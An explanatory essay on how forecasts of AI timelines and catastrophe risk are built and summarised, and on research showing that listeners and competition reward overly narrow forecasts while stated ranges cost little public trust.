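# The pressure to narrow public forecasts about AI timelines and risk

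## What an honest AI forecast looks like

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of capability or have a stated effect on the world. Researchers have published such forecasts for decades. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would reach human level by 2010, and by 1999 he had moved the date to 2040. A risk probability, informally called "p(doom)", is a stated chance that AI will cause a catastrophe such as human extinction.

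People's plans depend on forecasts of AI timelines and risk. A doctorate or a new research field takes years to produce results, so anyone thinking of starting one has to take some view of how much time is left. Ministers and reporters want the same forecasts, and they mostly ask for a single year or percentage, but few careful forecasters hold their views in that form.

### Mode, median and interval

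A forecaster can predict when an event will happen by dividing 100 percentage points among future years. She gives more points to the years she thinks are more likely and keeps a few for the possibility that the event never happens. The result is a probability distribution, which can be graphed as a curve over time.

The year with the tallest pile is the mode, the single most likely year. She finds the median by counting from the left until she reaches the fiftieth counter; the event is as likely as not to have happened by that year. She finds an 80% interval by removing the ten earliest and ten latest counters and noting the years that the other eighty span. An interval always has a probability attached. Without one, "sometime between 2027 and 2050" is only a range, and a listener cannot tell how surprised the speaker would be if the event fell outside it.

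For AI, the forecast curve nearly always has a long tail to the right. An event that has not happened yet cannot come earlier than today, but it could come many decades from now, so the probability is concentrated in the earlier years and trails off over the later ones. On such a curve, the mode comes before the median. The average date is no help, because it is undefined if the forecast gives any chance that the event never happens.

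One event isn't enough to check a probability distribution, but a forecaster's record over many forecasts can be checked. She is calibrated if her stated confidence matches how often she is right, so that about 80% of her 80% intervals contain the truth.

### One curve and three true summaries

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, belongs to the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. He has a reputation for forecasting early dates. He also publishes his full probability distribution for when an AI system will first be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord worked through that distribution in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* in March 2026.

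Kokotajlo's curve peaks in 2028, yet he gives only a 27% chance that the event will have happened by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050.

If a reporter asked Kokotajlo for the date, he could correctly say 2028, the single most likely year in his forecast, though he gives nearly a three in four chance that the event comes later. He could also correctly say 2030, his median, which is four years away. Ord objects that the median is an undistinguished point on the graph, and that "four years" hides the 10% chance Kokotajlo gives to the event coming within a year and the 10% chance he gives to it being more than 25 years away. Ord imagines a smart policymaker who listens to the full explanation and replies that Kokotajlo evidently has no idea, since the event could come next year or six presidential terms from now, with a one in five chance that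 it falls outside even that range. Ord thinks this is a fair summary and better than "four years", though he concedes that it understates how much information the forecast contains.

Ord divides Kokotajlo's distribution by US presidential term. It implies a 28% chance that the event comes in the present term, which ends in January 2029, 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after, and 24% for everything later. A 28% chance within one term is a definite and rather alarming claim, which somebody with no idea could not make. The most likely year is 2028, in the present term, but the most likely term is the next one, because the same forecast is grouped into longer periods.

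The second digit of these figures is not reliable. Kokotajlo explained in a note of 30 December 2025 that he kept the median from his group's model and then used his judgement to add uncertainty in both directions. He gave "say" a 9% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do almost everything people can) by the end of 2026, and "say" a 6% chance that it would still not exist in 2050. Taken literally, the 6% would put the top of an 80% interval a little before 2050, whereas Ord puts it a little after. The curve is also out of date. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought the forecast dates forward in April, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) did so again in November, giving a 35–65% chance of the same milestone before 2028.

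### Ord's case for a broad distribution

Ord's own forecast is for transformative AI, which he defines as AI that could take over the world if its aims were bad and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. This is a higher bar than Kokotajlo's. Ord's median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

Ord argues that other people's curves should be about as wide as his. Well-informed people have studied the question for years and still disagree by decades. Anyone with a narrow distribution has to believe that the people who disagree are very unlikely to be seeing things more clearly, but Ord says that between equals, the other person sees more clearly about half the time. These people also come from different fields, and no one person is in a good position to judge all their evidence and rules of thumb. So he suggests mixing their views. With the counters,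 this means combining several forecasters' layouts and scaling the total back down to a hundred. When their medians are far apart, the combined curve is wide.

Ord adds that many people in the dispute already hold wide distributions. In 2023 Kokotajlo, the researcher Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, each drew a distribution for when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but the distributions had the same shape, stretched by different amounts, and overlapped a good deal. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland put the 10th percentile for the full automation of coding in mid-2027, the median in mid-2032 and the 90th percentile in 2085. His 80% interval is 57 years wide, though the press would describe him as having short timelines.

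If some forecasters have earned more trust than others, the pool should favour them, and it may then be narrower. Track records do not yet settle whether some have. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with people who expected it later, and found that the two groups had predicted the year's progress about equally well. The later group did slightly better, by a margin too small to be statistically significant. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts over the 18 months to October 2026 and found larger differences between groups. Superforecasters, the people with the best records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress most, along with the general public. AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had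 been slightly too optimistic. That is a reason to put more probability on early dates. It is a weaker reason to take probability away from late dates, because these exercises mostly score short-run progress, and early and late forecasters disagree largely about whether better benchmark scores will quickly change the economy.

Ord's argument seems strongest as advice to people who read forecasts. A forecaster with good private evidence may be justified in holding a narrower distribution than the pooled one, but a reader who cannot inspect that evidence is not. A broad forecast can still allow for early arrival. Ord gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of coming within five years.

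### The spread among named forecasters

Some forecasters hardly change their dates. According to the AI Futures Project, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg has since 2001 put the odds of human-level AI by 2028 at 50%. Others revised their dates in November 2026, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected many of the revisions, along with his own, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026).

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Stated or reported |
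|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | human-level AI | 50% by 2028 | December 2025 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | November 2026 |
| Mowshowitz | AI that can take over AI research | somewhat under 50% in 2027 | November 2026 |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | superintelligence | by 2030 | November 2026 |
| Toby Ord | transformative AI | median 2038; 80% interval 3 to 100 years | March 2026 |
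| Ege Erdil | full automation of remote work | median 2045 | March 2026 |

Differences in the middle column explain some of the spread. Mowshowitz points out that one person may be forecasting when AI gains a capability, while another forecasts when it has an effect in the physical world or when human decisions stop mattering. Even forecasters who agreed about everything should put some of these events years after others. But these differences can't explain the whole gap, because Erdil's median is fifteen years later than Patel's for an event that is, if anything, easier.

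### What the surveys of researchers show

In an early survey, reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), the median answer was even odds of high-level machine intelligence around 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

Katja Grace runs the best-known series of surveys of AI researchers. In 2016 she wrote to researchers who had published at the leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. *Through a Glass Darkly* (Alexander, 2023) reports that she asked the main question in two ways. The median answer was 2061 for when unaided machines could accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2138 for when they could do the same for every occupation. Grace regarded these as two wordings of one question, yet the answers were 77 years apart.

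In her 2023 wave, the median for every task fell to 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. The median for full automation of labour fell from 2164 to 2116, which still left the two dates 69 years apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports these figures, and in early 2026 it still treated this wave as the latest large survey of its kind. A median that can shift 13 years in one year should come with a wide interval. On Ord's reading of the graphs, individual answers vary wildly, and the 80% intervals of the combined forecast stretch from years to centuries. "AI researchers expect human-level AI in 2047" reports one median accurately but describes the researchers' views poorly, because it leaves out how much they disagree and how uncertain the combined forecast is.

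The same series offers a rare chance to check calibration, because Grace also asked about smaller milestones, such as writing a high-school essay. Alexander graded the answers in 2023. The 2016 group did well: its errors fell evenly on both sides, and only one milestone, beating people at the video game Angry Birds, had missed its 90% interval. The 2022 group answered the same questions and did badly. Alexander counted nine milestones as reached, all earlier than the median forecast, and eight fell outside the 90% intervals. Forecasters call this overprecision, which means giving intervals too narrow for the confidence claimed. The eight misses were not independent, because ChatGPT, which came out three months after the survey closed, accounted for five new milestones by itself. Separate forecasts about AI tend to go wrong together, so a forecaster who has allowed for ordinary error on each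 of them may still have allowed too little.

Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a number of years that sounded reasonable instead of consulting a worked-out view. Over the six years between the two surveys, the typical milestone date moved three years later. It would not have moved if respondents had kept to fixed dates, and it would have moved six years if they had always given the same number of years from the present.

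*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the newest wave of expert AGI dates. Its panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The definition of AGI was demanding: a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

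Readers are likely to remember 2050 from this forecast, but that date is conditional. The median probability that the condition is met is 80%, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 40%, and it reaches 50% only some time between 2050 and 2065. Multiplying one median by another is rough, but the unconditional date is clearly later than 2050. The middle half of the typical expert's probability also spanned 26 years, from 2039 to 2065.

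Many members of the public have no date to give for human-level AI. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 1,026 Swedes in which only 28.4% expected AI ever to lead to machines that could do all types of jobs as well as humans.

### Why a risk probability is different

The interval in a date forecast describes the spread of possible outcomes, so the year in which AI first matches top experts will eventually fall inside or outside Kokotajlo's interval. The outcome cannot fall inside a risk estimate of "5–25%" in the same way, because that is a range of probabilities for a single event, and humanity will either survive or not.

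A range around a risk often reflects disagreement within a group, where one member says 5% and another says 25%. It can also come from one person who hasn't settled on an estimate. Suppose she thinks a full analysis is equally likely to bring her to 5% or to 25%. For any bet she has to make today, her probability is the average, 15%. But the range shows how far she expects her estimate to move if she learns more, which helps a listener judge whether further research is worth funding. The 35–65% range from Lifland and colleagues is also of this kind, even though it concerns a timeline. Whether something happens before 2028 is a yes-or-no question, so the most natural reading of the range is that the group's members disagreed.

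Public statements about risk are often less precise than any of these. In September 2026 Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, gave "at least a 10% chance" that AI could lead to human extinction (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). His estimate has a lower bound but no upper bound. The same month the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). A reader might take that phrase to mean 2% or 40%.

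Calibration is also much harder to establish for estimates of extinction risk. Forecasters can build a track record on benchmarks and product releases, but extinction offers no series of repeated cases. In any future where people are still around to keep score, the forecaster who gave the lower risk will score better, regardless of whose estimate was more accurate.

### From the curve to the headline

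An honest forecast of AI timelines is a lopsided probability distribution several decades wide, and an honest estimate of the risk of disaster is a percentage with some account of how firm it is. Both usually reach the public as a single number. Ord expects almost everyone to hear "four years" as something like three to five. Newspapers reported *AI 2027* as a dated prediction, although the AI Futures Project, which wrote it, says in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that it "cannot confidently predict a specific year".

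Forecasters have to simplify, since nobody can recite a full probability distribution in conversation. But a forecaster could say "probably within ten years, possibly within two, and I would not be astonished by forty", which takes a few seconds and conveys most of the distribution. Forecasters seldom speak like that in public, and when they do, their statement is usually reduced to a single figure.

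## Why listeners reward narrow answers and speakers supply them

A forecaster who answers "some time between 2027 and 2050" has a good chance of being right, yet many listeners would prefer a narrower answer that turned out to be wrong. In *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (1997), Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster reported finding this preference using trivia questions. In one study they showed people two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300", and told them the true number, 159. Ninety percent thought "140–150" was the better estimate, although only "50–300" contained the answer.

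These people had nothing at stake, and "50–300" is 25 times as wide as the other range, so the result doesn't show that people always prefer a wrong narrow answer to a right wide one. Yaniv and Foster proposed a formula for when the preference reverses.

### The accuracy-informativeness model

The formula starts from the idea that people judge an error against the precision the speaker claimed. Yaniv and Foster (1990), in *Judgement, Graininess and Categories*, imagine two men who both turn up for a meeting at 5:15. One had promised to come at "5:00 pm" and the other at "fivish", and the man who said "5:00 pm" seems later. To capture this, they divide the error by the width of the estimate:

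normalised error = |t − m| / g

Here t is the truth, g is the width of the estimate, and m is the speaker's best guess, or the midpoint of the estimate if she gave none. An estimate of 120–140 for the United Nations question has a midpoint 29 away from the truth and a normalised error of about 1.5. An estimate of 130–132 has a midpoint 28 away, but its normalised error is 14.

If listeners cared only about normalised error, a speaker could always improve her standing by widening her answer. The model therefore adds a penalty that grows with width. Isengildina and Mattos (2015), in *Accuracy-Informativeness Tradeoff for Interval Forecast Comparison*, give the exact form from the 1995 paper that introduced it:

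L = |t − m| / g + α ln(g)

L is the listener's dissatisfaction, or loss, so lower is better. Because the penalty uses a logarithm, widening a range from 2 years to 4 adds the same penalty as widening it from 20 to 40. α is how much the listener cares about informativeness, meaning how many possible answers a statement rules out. Its fitted value in the 1995 work was 0.74. At that value, "140–150" has a loss of 3.1 and "50–300" a loss of 4.1, which matches what the 90% chose. Only a listener with an α below about 0.4 would choose the wide estimate.

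*Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995) reports three studies in which participants ranked estimates by preference. The rankings fitted the formula, which adds an accuracy term to an informativeness term.

### Two forecasts of the same milestone

Suppose that in December 2026 two people each give an 80% interval for when an AI milestone will arrive. One says 2027–2029, and the other says 2027–2050, which is close to Kokotajlo's actual interval. The narrow interval is 2 years wide with a midpoint of 2028, and the wide one is 23 years wide with a midpoint in mid-2038. For simplicity, set α to 1.

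If the milestone arrives in 2031, the narrow forecast has missed, and its loss is 3/2 + ln(2), or 2.19. The wide forecast contained the right year, but its loss is 7.5/23 + ln(23), or 3.46, so the listener still prefers the narrow forecast. If the milestone arrives in 2035, the narrow forecast's loss is 4.19 and the wide one's is 3.29, so the listener prefers the wide forecast. The two losses are equal at about 2033, some four years after the narrow interval ended.

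With α at the fitted value of 0.74, the flip comes in about 2032. The date hardly changes if the second forecaster adds that her best guess is 2030. Measuring in months instead of years doesn't change it, because that adds the same amount to both losses.

The model's weak point is that it gives no special credit for a hit. Isengildina and Mattos tested this with 39 economics students, who said what they would pay for forecasts of a share price. When they fitted the original formula, α came out at 1.46, about twice the earlier value, which would put the flip in 2035. They got a better fit by letting hits count separately, and in that version the students would pay about $4 extra for a forecast that contained the final price, on a reference price of $30. With those coefficients, people should prefer the wide AI forecast as soon as the narrow one misses. But the same coefficients give the wrong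 answer for the United Nations question, and no forecast in the study was more than six dollars wide, so applying them to a 23-year interval is a large extrapolation. The flip date is best read as an illustration, and it depends heavily on how people judge a near miss.

### A score that rewards honesty

Statisticians score intervals with rules designed around the forecaster's incentives rather than the listener's taste. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster cannot expect to improve her score by reporting something other than what she believes. The standard proper rule for intervals penalizes her for the interval's width, plus a multiple of the distance by which the truth falls outside it. Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues (2018), in *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts*, give the usual multiple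 as 2 divided by the probability that the interval leaves out. An 80% interval leaves out 20%, so each year of a miss adds ten points to the penalty.

The penalty of ten points for each year by which the interval misses the truth gives the forecaster a reason to report her honest 80% interval. Suppose she considers moving the end from 2049 to 2050. The extra year adds one point to her penalty for certain, but removes ten points if the truth lies beyond 2050. The move lowers her expected penalty if she thinks the chance of that is more than one in ten, so she stops when exactly 10% of her probability lies beyond the end. The same reasoning applies to the start, which leaves 80% of her probability inside the interval.

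The table gives both measures for the two forecasts, and lower is better throughout.

| Milestone arrives | Listener's loss, 2027–2029 | Listener's loss, 2027–2050 | Interval score, 2027–2029 | Interval score, 2027–2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 0.69 | 3.59 | 2 | 23 |
| 2031 | 2.19 | 3.46 | 22 | 23 |
| 2033 | 3.19 | 3.37 | 42 | 23 |
| 2035 | 4.19 | 3.29 | 62 | 23 |

Under the interval score, the ranking flips just after the start of 2031. For an arrival in 2032 or early 2033, the listener in the model still prefers a forecast that does clearly worse on the proper score.

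A speaker can also use the listener's formula to choose the interval that will please most. Her expected loss is E/g + α ln(g), where E is the error she expects in her best guess and g is the width of her interval. This loss is lowest when g equals E/α. If her errors follow a bell curve and α is 0.74, this interval contains the truth about 41% of the time and is less than half as wide as her honest 80% interval. A forecaster whose private views are perfectly calibrated therefore has a reason to narrow them before she speaks.

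Interval scores can be hard to compare for lopsided forecasts like those for AI, because an 80% interval can be defined in two ways. It can leave out 10% of the probability at each end, or it can be the shortest stretch of years that holds 80%. On a curve with a long right tail, the shortest stretch starts and ends earlier. Askanazi and colleagues show that ranking intervals fairly is very hard, and perhaps impossible, if forecasters haven't said which kind they are using. They prefer the whole distribution, which Kokotajlo and Ord publish but reporters rarely ask for.

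### The rules of conversation

Yaniv and Foster explain listeners' preference for narrow answers using the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation. Grice thought that people understand each other because they expect speakers to follow certain rules, which he called maxims. Under the maxim of quality, a speaker should be truthful and have evidence for what she says. Under the maxim of quantity, she should give as much information as the listener needs. A speaker who knows too little to satisfy both has to choose between them. Yaniv and Foster give the example of a forecast that inflation will be between 1% and 55%, which is almost certainly true but useless.

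Listeners who expect speakers to follow the rules of conversation also read meaning into precision. *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days* (Zhang and Schwarz, 2012) found that consumers take an estimate in finer units to be more precise and have more confidence in it. A forecaster who answers a reporter with "2028" therefore implies that she knows the date to within a year or so, when she may have meant only that 2028 is the most likely year and many others are nearly as likely. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) reviews this research and concludes that precision suggests expertise when it is plausible. An exact figure for something nobody could calculate may make the speaker less credible, which puts some limit on how much speakers gain by narrowing their answers.

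Timing strengthens the incentive to narrow. Yaniv and Foster point out that a listener can judge how informative a forecast is as soon as she hears it, but has to wait to learn whether it was accurate. When the two AI forecasts appear, nobody can calculate either error, so listeners can compare only the width penalties, 0.69 against 3.14. The narrow forecaster is rewarded in December 2026, and any punishment for being wrong comes in the 2030s, if people still remember what she said.

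One way out of the conflict is to say "I don't know". Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) let people choose how coarse or fine to make their answers. Those who knew little often gave finer answers than their confidence justified, because they wanted to be informative. When "don't know" was an available answer, people could use it to avoid choosing between an informative answer and one they were confident in. Ord's imaginary policymaker treats a wide forecast as an admission of ignorance, and an expert on an AI panel can seldom admit ignorance because the organisers invited her in the belief that she knows.

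### Overprecision

In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy distinguish overprecision, which means giving intervals that are too narrow, from two other kinds of overconfidence: overrating one's own performance and overrating one's rank among other people. The distinction is useful because the other two often reverse, while overprecision in interval estimates is much steadier. People underrate their own scores on easy tasks and think they are worse than others on hard ones.

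In a 1997 study, Yaniv and Foster put 42 general-knowledge questions, such as the height of Mount Everest, to three groups of a little over 40 people each. One group had to give 95% intervals, and these contained the truth 43% of the time. A second group answered as if a friend had asked in casual conversation, using whatever scale they felt comfortable with, coarse or fine, and their answers contained the truth 55% of the time. The third group gave a best guess with a plus-or-minus error, and their ranges contained the truth 45% of the time. Being told to aim for 95% did not make people's intervals significantly wider.

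Nobody in the 95% group was calibrated. To be right 95% of the time, the best of them would have needed intervals five times as wide, and the median person 17 times as wide. For someone who guesses that the US population is 200–260 million, an interval five times as wide would be 80–380 million, and one 17 times as wide would start below zero. Experts seem to have the same problem. Yaniv and Foster cite work by Russo and Schoemaker in which business managers gave 90% intervals on questions from their own industries and were right 38% to 58% of the time.

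The intervals were still informative, because people gave wider ones on questions where their errors were larger. In the 95% group, the correlation between interval width and error size averaged 0.76. Such an interval is more useful as a rough guide to how far off the speaker may be than as a range that will nearly always contain the answer.

People might also give overly narrow ranges for reasons unrelated to pleasing a listener. *The samplr package*, a paper on software that models human judgement, follows an account in which a person asked for an estimate thinks of a fixed number of possible values and then stops. A handful of values understates the true spread. If someone thinks of three dates at random from her own distribution and sincerely reports the earliest and latest as her range, the truth will fall between them only half the time, even if her distribution is perfectly calibrated.

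### Is it reasonable to guess narrowly?

The philosophers Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern think that overprecision comes largely from applying a sensible habit where it doesn't fit. In their view, people asked for an interval give a guess instead, and a good guess trades some accuracy for informativeness. Suppose Joe has a 45% chance of becoming mayor, Don 35% and Ron 20%. If a friend asks who will win, "Joe" is a fine answer, although it will probably be wrong. "Joe or Don" is also fine for someone who cares more about being right. "Don" is a bad answer because it is as informative as "Joe" but less likely to be true.

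The reward for narrow answers explains three findings that are odd if people are simply too sure of themselves. People give intervals of about the same width whether the experimenter asks for 75% or 99% confidence. They also don't believe their own intervals. In one study, people gave ten 90% intervals and then estimated, on average, that six of the ten were right. Finally, their intervals contain the truth more often if the experimenter asks for the two ends separately. In one study, 80% intervals contained the truth 39% of the time when the experimenter asked for them directly, and 57% of the time when the experimenter asked for a low number and a high number in turn. Asking for the ends separately removes the reward for narrowness because, as Dorst and Mandelkern point out, a narrower interval rules out more possible answers, whereas "60 million" is no more informative than "50 million"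 as an answer to "what number are you 95% sure is too low?"

They add that honest 90% intervals would ruin ordinary conversation. A guest would say she'll arrive for dinner between 5 and 8, and a host would say he expects between 3 and 30 people.

One reader of their essay objected that the usefulness of rough guesses in conversation doesn't excuse someone who understands what a 90% interval is, could produce one and would benefit from doing so. If she still gives a 60% interval, the reader argued, she has made a mistake by her own standards. Dorst answered that most studies don't pay people for honest intervals, and that it is hard to design a payment that works. If experimenters rewarded people for getting exactly nine out of ten right, the best strategy would be to give nine intervals from zero to infinity and one that was certain to be wrong. The interval score prevents this trick by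 penalizing wide intervals, so a fair test is possible. Dorst also argued that a habit that serves people well may not be worth dropping for the small sums experimenters offer.

Other evidence suggests that people give narrow answers even when broader ones would serve them better. Yaniv and Foster describe experiments in which Bar-Hillel and Neter asked people to guess which category a described person belonged to. People often picked a narrow category, such as the physics department, over a broader one that included it, such as the natural sciences. The broader guess was always at least as likely to be right, and in one experiment it also paid better.

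The defence works best where both sides know the convention and little depends on the answer. A host who hears "5:30ish" knows roughly how late the guest may be, but a minister who hears "2027–2029" has no such experience. She may take the range as near-certain when the speaker privately gives it 40%. The speaker also had plenty of time to choose the wording.

### Carlini's readers

The security researcher Nicholas Carlini found the same narrowness in forecasts about AI. In late 2024 he asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, and asked for 90% intervals for numerical answers. Carlini (2025) published the distribution of answers in February 2025, before anyone could know which were right.

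Carlini asked readers to forecast what share of the other participants the best off-the-shelf AI system would beat in a recognised programming contest. Their intervals were so narrow and scattered that at most half could contain the true figure, whatever it turned out to be. A reader with no idea could have answered "0 to 100". Some put the top of their interval below 50%, a level Carlini thought models had probably already passed when he asked.

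Answers to many of the other questions followed similar patterns. A few readers were 90% sure that the most valuable AI lab would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion. Another gave a range of $2 billion to $20 trillion. Readers who thought training a single model might cost tens of billions of dollars gave much wider intervals than those who were sure it would stay under one billion. Carlini saw overconfidence both in people who expected AI to put everyone out of work and in people who thought it was a fad.

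Carlini's respondents were volunteers who already read his site, and the strict argument that half must be wrong applies only to the programming question. A group can do badly on one question and still be calibrated over many. But Carlini judged his readers overconfident across all 30 questions, even though their intervals were fairly wide on at least one, and Alexander's tally of the 2022 survey of AI researchers suggests that professionals do no better. Carlini's readers also answered through a web form, with no reporter or minister to impress. At least some of the narrowness in public forecasts must therefore come from habit, or from private distributions that are already too narrow, rather than from the pressure of an audience.

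### Competition among advisers

Public forecasters also compete with one another. In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, Radzevick and Moore (2011) tested how competition affected the advice that volunteers sold in experiments. According to a New Scientist report quoted in Neuroscience Marketing's *Convince with Confidence*, the customers earned cash by guessing people's weights from photographs. In each of eight rounds, a customer bought advice from one of four advisers. Customers could see how confident each adviser was, but not which weight the adviser had chosen.

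In this experiment, a more confident estimate was a narrower one. Ariely, a behavioural economist, explains that the advisers divided percentages among ranges of weight, much as a forecaster divides them among years. One adviser might put 70% on 170–179 pounds, while another might spread that 70% over several ranges.

More confident advisers found more buyers from the start, and advisers' answers became more precise over the rounds. This escalation disappeared when each customer had only one adviser and chose whether to buy. Those advisers were still overconfident, and confidence still helped them sell, so competition made an existing tendency worse. In later rounds, customers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence outweighed this.

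Paul Price and Eric Stone found that people thought the more confident financial adviser knew more and had been right more often, even when that was false, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001).

The strongest evidence against the idea that listeners reward narrow answers comes from Gaertig and Simmons (2023), who ran 12 studies with 17,615 participants. In all but one study, people were at least slightly more likely to follow the same best guess if it came with an interval. But participants chose between their own forecast and one adviser's, never between a narrow adviser and a wide one. Adding an interval may therefore not hurt a forecaster who is the only expert in the room, and she may still lose the audience to a more precise rival.

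Gaertig and Simmons also cite earlier research showing that people favour overconfident advisers over calibrated ones mainly when it is hard to find out who was right. Radzevick and Moore's customers had eight rounds to learn from. Someone choosing between forecasts of when AI will match top experts gets one result, years later, and until then must judge the forecasters mostly by their manner.

Outside the laboratory the evidence is thinner. The blog post *When Confidence Trumps Competence*, on Isegoria, describes an analysis of how many followers forecasters gained. Accurate predictions brought a small increase, and confidence had nearly three times the effect. Confident people may differ from cautious ones in other ways that attract followers, such as how often they post, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

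If audiences do choose in this way, public forecasts can become narrower without any forecaster changing her mind or misstating her view. Forecasters differ in how wide their distributions are, and those with narrow ones are invited and quoted more often. The public then hears forecasts that are more precise than the field's opinion.

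## Whether giving a range costs trust

Listeners choosing between two forecasters often prefer the one with the narrower forecast. Usually, though, they hear only one forecaster, and she worries that they will stop believing her if she says the date could be much earlier or later. Many scientists and journalists assume that listeners will. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) note that the US National Academies have advised science communicators that people generally dislike uncertainty. Earlier experiments were few and their results mixed, so van der Bles and colleagues ran five of their own.

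They measured whether readers believed a figure was reliable (trust in the number) and whether readers believed the people who produced it were trustworthy (trust in the source). A reader may doubt a figure but still trust the statistician who admitted it was uncertain.

### Unemployment, tigers and the BBC

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about the number of unemployed people in the UK, the number of tigers left in India or the rise in global temperature since 1880. One group saw only a best estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. A second group also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". A third group saw the estimate with verbal uncertainty, a sentence stating that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower", without numbers to show by how much.

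| What people read | How uncertain the number seemed | Trust in the number (1–7) | Trust in the source (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate only | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate and range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate and verbal uncertainty | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range lowered trust in the number by a fifth of a point, which was not statistically significant, while the sentence lowered it by a whole point. The effect size d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual answers, was 0.17 for the range and 0.75 for the sentence. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

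To test whether width matters, van der Bles and colleagues showed 877 more people the unemployment figure with the original range, a range half as wide or a range twice as wide. Some participants instead saw matching phrases, from "slightly" to "a lot higher or lower". Trust in both the number and the source was about 0.3 points higher for the versions with the least uncertainty than for the original. But trust did not fall steadily as the uncertainty grew, since the versions with the most uncertainty did not differ significantly from either.

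All three of those ranges were narrow, since even the doubled one reached only about 10% either side of the estimate. The third experiment used a much wider one. Its 1,200 participants read a news-style article about a fall in UK unemployment, estimated at 116,000 with a range of 17,000 to 215,000. Trust in the number did not fall significantly when the article gave the range beside the best estimate. It fell by about half a point when the article gave only the range, and by a similar amount when the article said "116,000 (±99,000)". No version lowered trust in the source compared with the article without a range.

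Unemployment figures seldom make people angry, so the fourth experiment used migration from the EU, with a sample of 1,050 people that matched the UK population by age, gender and region. Only expressing the uncertainty in words reduced trust in the number, from 3.90 to 3.28. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less in every version, but they reacted to the uncertainty as everyone else did.

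The last test ran on the BBC News website on 15 October 2019. Readers of a live story about unemployment saw the rate as 3.9%, as "an estimated 3.9%", or as an estimated 3.9% "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Among the 1,531 who answered the survey, those who saw the range thought the figure slightly less certain, but they trusted the figure, the statisticians and the journalist as much as the others did. The readers had chosen to take part, about three quarters were men, and they already rated the statisticians above 5 out of 7. The range was also only 0.4 percentage points wide.

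Van der Bles and colleagues pooled their four online experiments and found that putting a range beside a best estimate lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and trust in the source by 0.03. Expressing the uncertainty in words lowered trust by 0.55 and 0.21 respectively, and no form of uncertainty raised it.

### Hospital admissions and future deaths

These figures all described the past or present, and people may react differently when an expert is unsure about the future. They might forgive the uncertainty more easily because nobody can know the future, or trust her less because a forecast already sounds doubtful. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues tested both kinds of figure early in the COVID-19 pandemic (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023).

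Their first study covered 10,519 people in 12 countries between March and May 2020. Participants read that about 17% of people aged 70–80 who caught the virus needed hospital care. Some also saw "range between 10% and 34%", and others saw a sentence saying there was some uncertainty. On average, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and the sentence lowered it by 0.26. Only the sentence significantly lowered trust in the source, by 0.12. These effects varied little between countries, although the range lowered trust in the number more in South Korea than elsewhere. A sample this large can detect differences that hardly matter in practice, such as the 0.15-point drop caused by the range.

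The second study, in May 2020, had 2,309 people in the UK read either an estimate of average daily deaths over the past week (555, range 439 to 698) or a projection for the coming week (591, range 371 to 1,081). The pattern of trust was the same for both. Trust in the number averaged 4.12 without any statement of uncertainty, 4.23 with the range and 3.76 with a sentence stating the uncertainty. Only the average for the sentence differed significantly from the other two. Trust in the source did not change.

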